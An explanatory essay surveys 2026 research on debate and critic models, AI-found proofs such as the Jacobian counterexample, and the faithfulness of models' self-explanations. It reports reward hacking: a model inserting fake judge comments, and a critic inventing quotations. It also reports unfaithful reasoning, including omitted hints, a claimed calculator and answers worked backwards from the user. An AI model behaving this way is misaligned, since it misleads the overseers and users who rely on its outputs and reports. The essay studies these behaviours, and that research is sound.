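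Debate helped less consistently when models acted as judges. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise what the critic had written without checking it.

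Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible for human readers too. A reader can test a specific objection but learns much less from knowing only that two models disagree. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. They also found that a single critique brought nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so asking a second model for its strongest objection may be enough.

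### Clarity or persuasion?

All these training methods reward a model for a judge's approval, which the model can win by being persuasive instead of clear. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on hard maths problems, rewarding it only for the approval of a weaker, fixed model. The rewards kept rising, but after a while the share of right answers fell. The model had begun to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

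The researchers then added a critic, whose reward rose the more often the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The share of right answers peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the known answers. More importantly, the share then stayed near its peak. This matters because in a subject without known answers, nobody could see the peak and stop training there.

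But the critic also learned to persuade. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. They told it to confirm correct solutions but didn't reward it for doing so, and it almost stopped. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing. Letting the solver reply improved the weaker judge's verdicts, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown whether critiques from a model trained this way would help or mislead a human reader.

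Training a model against an opponent still seems better than training it without one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other. Training a model to persuade judges without an opponent brought no such improvement.

The prover-verifier game has a stronger safeguard, because the researchers know the answers. A helpful prover loses reward when the verifier gives its wrong answer a high score. But this safeguard covers only the final answer, so a right answer with a missing or faulty step can still earn the full reward if the verifier scores it highly. Researchers could also reward sound steps, but somebody would have to label each one, and Kirchner and colleagues describe that kind of human supervision as expensive.

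## Can language models explain results that people did not find themselves?

Language models can help people understand results that no person found, but in the best-documented cases of 2026, people wrote the readable explanations themselves. Models produced proofs faster than mathematicians could absorb them, and a computer could often confirm a proof before anyone could explain why the theorem holds. A controlled study suggests that how well a model solves problems does not reliably predict how much people learn from it.

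### Planning together, solving alone

In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested 118 people, who first worked out a strategy for a problem with a model and then had to carry out the solution on their own. For example, someone might learn from a model to count all the squares on a chessboard, large and small, by size. She would then have to add up the 64 smallest squares, the 49 of the next size, and so on down to the 1 largest, to get 204 by herself.

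People tended to do better after working with models that score higher on standard tests, but some models' results were far from what their scores would predict. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to train for. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because several models shared the 118 participants. The test was also fairly lenient, because people solved the problem they had just discussed and could follow the plan without understanding why it worked.

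### What a computer-checked proof leaves out

Many of the proofs that models found in 2026 come with a formal version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer verifies that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions or earlier results, so it can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it.

Long before AI, people could check a proof without understanding it. In the blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls his first term as a graduate student in 1985, when his adviser gave him a handwritten manuscript. He spent many hours on it until he was satisfied that every step was right. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, but Fortnow had none to give.

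The steps of a proof that readers need the least help with can be the hardest to write in Lean. Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the same blog. One classic proof relies on the fact that a computer can quickly combine the results of several quick calculations. This is so obvious that he left it out when he explained the proof a year earlier, but it is very complicated to formalise. A formal proof has to include both the obvious steps that a person would skip and the surprising ones they would dwell on, without marking which are which.

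The website Hexagon labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", although a computer has verified its result in full. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), independent researchers and the Lean community confirmed the proof, but critics still complained that the text was rushed and hard to follow.

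### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if inputs close to each other always give different outputs, so that the map can be undone locally, then no two inputs anywhere share an output and the whole map can be undone.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a map on three numbers that disproves the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*). He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle, and others published Lean checks on the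 same day.

Part of the check needs only fractions. If the inputs are x, y and z, the first output is

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy).

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), this output is −1/4. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), it is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4. The other two outputs are 0 in both cases, and a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same three outputs. Confirming that the map can be undone locally takes a longer but routine calculation.

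Anyone who does these sums knows that the conjecture is false, but not why. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, takes up that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map of this kind to be locally invertible, more than 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, and the three polynomials that define it have only 360 coefficients between them. Finding one by brute force therefore looks hopeless. (Tao's post gives the number of cancellations as 1,299. The formula beside it comes to 1,329, a harmless slip that a proof checker would have rejected.)

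Tao starts with a much more familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The input is the pair of factors and the output is their product, a cubic. For example, t³ + t² − 2t equals t(t² + t − 2), (t − 1)(t² + 2t) and (t + 2)(t² − t). These three inputs share an output because the cubic has three roots, and any of them can be the root of the linear factor.

Inputs close to each other still don't collide. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots (−2, 0 and 1) move slightly, and it remains clear which one came from the linear factor. The one exception would be making one factor a little larger and the other correspondingly smaller, which leaves the product unchanged. Tao rules this out with a condition that fixes the scale and also prevents the two factors from sharing a root.

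The conjecture is about maps whose inputs can be any three numbers, so Tao also has to show that three free numbers can describe all the permitted pairs of factors. He proves by calculation that they can if he fixes one particular coefficient of the cubic, but he says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this step. Readers can therefore verify the step, but even the readable account does not fully explain it.

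Other people had already explained the map geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation in less specialised algebra as an exercise for himself. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, but he decided what needed explaining and in what order. He may also have learned more from writing the explanation than he would have from reading one, since people learn more when they do the thinking themselves.

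*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less of the map than Tao's construction does. It derives which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map from some simple properties, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients as well, up to a change of variables. The paper also claims that AI systems provide no explanations for their answers, which is too sweeping, since a model will produce an explanation of almost anything on request.

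But a model can explain a result newer than its training data only if the user provides the paper or the model searches for it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a day or two after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample. Its training data presumably ended before the announcement.

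### Simpler proofs within days

In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set each of n variables to "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. Under their hypothesis, a better method might slow the exponential growth but could never eliminate it.

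Any method whose exponent grows even slightly more slowly than n would refute this. OpenAI's exponent is roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n), a bigger improvement than the refutation requires. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aim for simplicity instead of the best bound. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow advises anyone who wants to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's proof. He doesn't say whether O'Donnell or Kintali had help from a model. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation than those the companies had released.

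O'Donnell and Kintali could simplify the proof because they knew which part of the result other researchers cared about. A model could presumably do the same if asked, but someone first has to see that the sharper bound isn't worth making the proof less clear. The earlier Lean version also proves a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper, though for a different reason, so readers can't cite the computer's check for the exact formula in the paper.

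This was a favourable case because the hypothesis was famous, many theorists wanted to know why it had failed, and a weaker theorem was enough. Most of the 712 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October are unlikely to get that much attention.

People complained that those papers were badly written. Fortnow finds this a little unfair, because early versions of human proofs are often messy too, and he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones. He repeats his colleague Noam Nisan's remark that a badly written proof can teach readers more, because they have to work out the details themselves, but he doesn't accept this as an excuse. He thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them, and he recommends that readers who are stuck on a step ask a model for help. The comparison is one expert's impression, but the advice is sensible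 because it leads readers to ask specific questions.

### Who turns proofs into understanding?

OpenAI came to describe its own papers as unfinished. It promised better exposition and money for workshops on understanding the major results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October papers. Three weeks later, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its newest manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to work out what the results mean. For the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, it asked Ryan Williams, as well as Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis.

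The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that OpenAI consults, objected to the way the company was doing this. In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the group expressed respect for the chosen scientists but insisted that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was delaying the release of work because it needed to finish the Lean proof. Once that was done, the group saw no scientific reason to wait. O'Donnell and Kintali's proofs support the group's position, since Fortnow doesn't list either of them among the experts OpenAI had picked.

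The wider dispute had started in September, a few days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Twenty-five Fields Medalists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can now solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

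A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for insight, because a person could hardly find one without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about the idea and simplifying it until it was fit for a textbook. A model can supply a solution without anybody gaining an insight. The medallists also warn that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

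Many mathematicians already held similar views. Leiden University (2026) quotes Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, on an earlier declaration from June: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, and that the profession mistook them for its product well before any model was trained. This argument puts some of the blame on mathematicians, who have long rewarded one another for theorems.

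The declaration also received more qualified support. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, collected responses from several academics. Eom Sang-il, who leads a mathematics group at the Institute for Basic Science, agreed that some companies care only about solving a problem and neglect understanding it. Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, worried that students who ask a model for a solution see only one approach. But Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University, warned against concluding that researchers should keep AI out. He thinks its results can be part of research if people verify, interpret and take responsibility for them.

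The medallists themselves write that AI could accelerate real understanding, so the disagreement is mostly about whether understanding will follow once a proof exists. Understanding followed within days for the Jacobian counterexample and the exponential time hypothesis. When hundreds of papers appear at once, there may not be enough people willing to do for each what Tao and O'Donnell did. Models that explain well could partly make up for that shortage, and Shi and colleagues' design would be a good way to test whether they do. Mathematicians would study a new theorem with an exposition by a model or a person, then try to prove a related theorem without either exposition.

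### When the experts' answers are wrong

Researchers usually judge a model's explanations by comparing them with what experts know. That becomes harder when the model is right and the experts are wrong, as happened in a 2026 test of theoretical physics.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the specialists changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers, for example by moving a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. The researchers marked only the final answers, nearly all of which were numbers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it.

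The first marking had put Astra's score in the high eighties. Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, wrote in a post quoted by Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, that when the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, and Astra in particular, kept responding that the experts' answers were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors. A score in the high eighties means 43 or 44 right answers out of 50, so five or six verdicts must have changed. These changes may not all have been due to experts' errors, because the researchers also adjusted the marking for two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified.

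Astra's insistence was useful because it led the experts to recheck work that they could verify independently. It was not evidence that Astra was right, since models can be just as insistent when they are wrong. The team looked for errors where models and experts disagreed, so it could have missed mistakes that both had made.

Other physics tests have had similar problems. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) notes that leading models officially scored 32 per cent on one set of research problems and 47 per cent on the physics part of another. Physicists at Yale re-graded such tests and found that the evaluations were broken and that the models were already close to the maximum score.

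These results cast some doubt on studies that use a panel of experts as the standard, such as the one on superconductivity. If a specialist marks a statement as wrong, the specialist could be the one who is mistaken. But many of the faults the experts found in that study were omissions, which anyone can confirm by looking up the missing papers. Experts are still a good standard if they have to show what an answer got wrong and someone rechecks the cases where the model disagrees with them.

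TheoPhysEval doesn't show that Astra can explain physics, because nobody graded its explanations. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and decided which question to answer with it. Their experts could recalculate a disputed number, but the law professors who preferred Gemini's answers to their colleagues' could not check an answer that way. If a model gave a better reason for a legal rule than any of them knew, they could tell it was better only by thinking it through.

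## Does a model's account of its own answer show how it reached that answer?

A model's account of its own answer doesn't reliably show how the model reached it, but it has some value. Researchers have found models describing methods they didn't use and leaving out hints that had changed their answers. Yet in tests of 18 models, explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would answer in similar cases. Explanations written by a different model helped almost as much. In a small study where people made the predictions, explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy.

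### How researchers saw the model add

The clearest mismatch is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's explanation described carrying the 1, but the model had combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. The researchers could get the explanation by asking for it, but the computation was harder to see because a single unit in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the "replacement model" they built, which approximates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. They used 30 million of these components, called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.

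To find the features involved in addition, the researchers had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 sums in all, and recorded when each feature was active. They then traced how the features influenced one another during 36 + 59. One chain led from "add something near 57" to "the sum is near 92". Another detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and led to "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers also traced the conversation in which the model went on to mention carrying, and found that it had reached its answer there by the same method, using the same features.

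Tracing a stand-in produces only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers also changed features inside the original. The feature for 6 + 9 was active even in texts without sums, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers start from about 1959, so the model has to add 36 and 59 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

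The model's description was partly right. It included the fact that 6 and 9 make 15, and the model does seem to have memorised such facts, as children do. But the researchers found no sign that the model carried the 1.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add much as one moves the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving nine hours forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15. A chatbot's account of its addition can be faithful without mentioning a spiral. For Claude, "I estimated the total and looked up the last digit" would have been detailed enough.

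### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude described carrying after it had given its answer, so the description can't have influenced the sum. A chain of thought comes first, and the model computes its answer partly from the steps it has written, so those steps may help determine the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the written steps' effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

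Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and it actually computed the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their tools could have missed one.

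In the last case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 in its next step, so it worked backwards from the user's answer and presented 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer. The user's suggestions didn't have this effect on the square root, which the model always got right.

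A reader could catch the false step with a calculator, which gives a cosine of about 0.76 (or 0.92 if the number is in degrees). But the reader couldn't tell from this check that the model had started from the user's answer. If that answer had been correct, working backwards would have produced correct steps, and the reader would have found no error.

### Hints that models leave out

Researchers who can't see inside a model can introduce something that may influence its answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an expert. Young reports that the cues changed models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

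Chen and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in 2025 by testing six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

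Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

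| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 75 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied different standards. When Young used a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 70 to 83 per cent.

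Some of the switches may also have been due to chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because of a comma. One of Young's hints only moved the wrong answer to first place, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance caused all of those switches, and just as many with every other hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches attributed to a supposed earlier answer. Leaving those out would raise the rate in the first row to about 50 per cent, still the lowest in the table.

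Most people read a model's answer rather than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the answers and the chains of thought for words related to the hint, in almost the same set of cases.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the answer left out something that appeared in the reasoning. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained hint-related words 93 per cent of the time, while none of its 819 answers did. This is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask them to explain their choice. The search also counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may contain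 for other reasons. Still, someone who wants to know what influenced a model should read its reasoning if they can.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A user who tested the model only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges hints in general.

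Mayne and colleagues object that newer models are swayed by planted hints less often, so these tests have less to measure. The tests also show only whether a model mentions one unusual influence, not whether its explanations of ordinary decisions are any good.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary decisions by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The test has four steps:

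1. A model reads a short description, for example of an employee, and predicts whether that person will soon leave the company. It also explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick a similar employee from the same set of records, who differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both employees and the first model's answer. It guesses what the first model will answer about the new employee, once without the explanation and once with it.
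4. The first model answers the question about the new employee, and the researchers check both guesses.

The similar cases came from existing records because invented ones can be impossible. An earlier method had generated a case of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

The researchers call this score normalized simulatability gain. It is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy from seeing the explanation, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.30, which means the predictor makes 30 per cent fewer mistakes with the explanation.

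The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business, income and moral dilemmas, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, by between 11 and 37 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
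| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has the highest score, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily explain itself better. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, the explanations written for users had higher gains than the chains of thought, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The predictors may have had trouble finding the deciding factor in the longer text.

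Without an explanation, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often, and part of the gain comes from correcting this. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and 20 per cent with it. An explanation that merely sounds confident about the original answer might have some of this effect. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

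### Explanations borrowed from another model

If any sensible explanation helps, the gains are only weak evidence of self-knowledge. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet emphasised that her salary was low and her position junior for her age and degree. When asked about a similar woman with a postgraduate degree who had been there for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations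 were swapped.

Most cases are less clear-cut. The table shows the average gain for up to three of the best models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than those borrowed from other models in every family, by margins too consistent to be chance. But the borrowed explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain, so only a small part of the gain depends on which model wrote the explanation. The models' own explanations may still be faithful, since models trained on similar text may well decide such cases for similar reasons.

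### When every predictor was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the answer wrong after seeing it. About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The figure probably overstates how often explanations are deceptive or even wrong, because it also counts cases the predictors would have got wrong without an explanation.

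In one version of the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that both options would kill four people and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the sexes were swapped, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also defended continuing on principle, then swerved when the sexes were swapped.

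Both models broke the principle they had stated, and in both versions they chose the option that killed the men. The victims' sex may have determined their choices, but each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked this example because it was striking. Repeating both versions many times would show whether the preference is stable.

Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain there was −30 per cent, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. One possible reason is that training teaches models which moral reasons are acceptable to give, whether or not those reasons determine their answers.

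In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and its explanation mainly cited her occupation. When the researchers changed her to black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less, though its explanation of the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across all the income cases, misleading explanations were 60 per cent more common when education was changed, but no more common when race, sex or age was changed. The explanations more often failed to convey how the models weighed an obviously relevant fact, and didn't seem to systematically conceal bias.

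### What happens when people do the predicting

Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

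| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The gain would be about 5 per cent by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Confidence rose by more than a point.

The participants' notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also settled the second question. For example, GPT-4 explained that American schools give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant correctly inferred its answer to a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. They made predictions worse when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the second question. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4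 would judge police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Models gained much more from the same kind of explanation. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 points for a weaker one. The models could decline to predict, so part of this increase may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so Mayne and colleagues' results may not hold for human readers. People may overlook information that a model uses, or read more into an explanation than it contains.

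Hong and Roth's study is small, and its explainer is an old model. It is worth repeating with a current model and with Mayne and colleagues' cases, in which a single fact about a patient or employee is often decisive.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing your own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, because you normally don't need to watch yourself eat to know that you are hungry. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if its report draws on internal information that an outside observer can't get.

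A model's correct description of itself isn't enough to show that it drew on its own internal process. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model can write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature setting, which controls how random its choice of words is. But a different model can identify the setting equally well by reading the sentence.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records lacked. But Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities they assigned to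 those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of privileged access. Models that reason before answering could get this advantage by reading their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models' explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 points, even though these models don't write a chain of thought.

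Another interpretation is that a model has stable leanings, which shape both its answers and its explanations. Someone who always cares about punctuality may not remember why they rejected a job applicant, but they can usually explain the decision by asking themselves what would matter to them. In the same way, GPT-5.2 may regularly weigh heavily how long people have been in a job. It could then cite this factor correctly without access to the computation behind a particular answer.

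The experiments with hints help to separate these possibilities, because a hint changes the cause of one answer without changing the model's general leanings. A model with good access to that cause should mention the hint. Models in Young's study often did, at rates between 40 and 90 per cent, but any observer could also read the hint in the prompt. The addition case is a better test of access, because nothing in the text revealed the two parallel computations, and the model's description missed them.

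### What a correct prediction establishes

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Carrying the 1 gives the right answer to every sum, so the schoolbook account predicts every sum that Claude gets right. Carrying and Claude's actual method give different answers only when something goes wrong. Suppose the model estimates 31 + 42 as roughly 67 and correctly works out that the last digit is 3. It would then answer 63, the nearest number to 67 that ends in 3, instead of 73. Someone who believed the schoolbook account would not expect that mistake, because the sum involves no carrying that the model could forget.

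A prediction is therefore good evidence about the process only if the observer chooses a case where rival accounts disagree. In the trolley example, swapping the sexes should make no difference if the choice was based on the principle of not swerving, but should flip the choice if it was based on the victims' sex. Varying a case at random is much less informative, because many accounts may predict the same answer.

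A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful, because some models give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could predict those perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a gain of only 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 36 per cent. That leaves a gap of 42 points, so inconsistency isn't the main reason the predictions failed. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the options were equivalent. That explanation may have been faithful, but the researchers could check this only by asking the same question many times.

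Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer. Mayne and colleagues had models explain some answers before giving them and others afterwards. When the explanation comes first, the model computes its answer partly from that explanation, which may therefore influence the answer it is supposed to explain.

For many purposes, it is enough to know which facts a decision depends on. If a model gives the applicant's income as its reason for refusing a loan, the lender can resubmit the application with a higher income, and then with the original income and a different postcode. If only the postcode changes the decision, the stated reason was wrong, however the model works inside. If only the income changes it, the reason has passed a fair test for that applicant. But the test covers only the facts the lender thinks to vary, and the model may rely on others.

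### What a look inside can add

Looking inside a model can reveal causes that nobody had thought to test, and sometimes confirm an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision and explained that the case pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model had written the word. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The stated reason therefore seems to have been an important cause of the answer.

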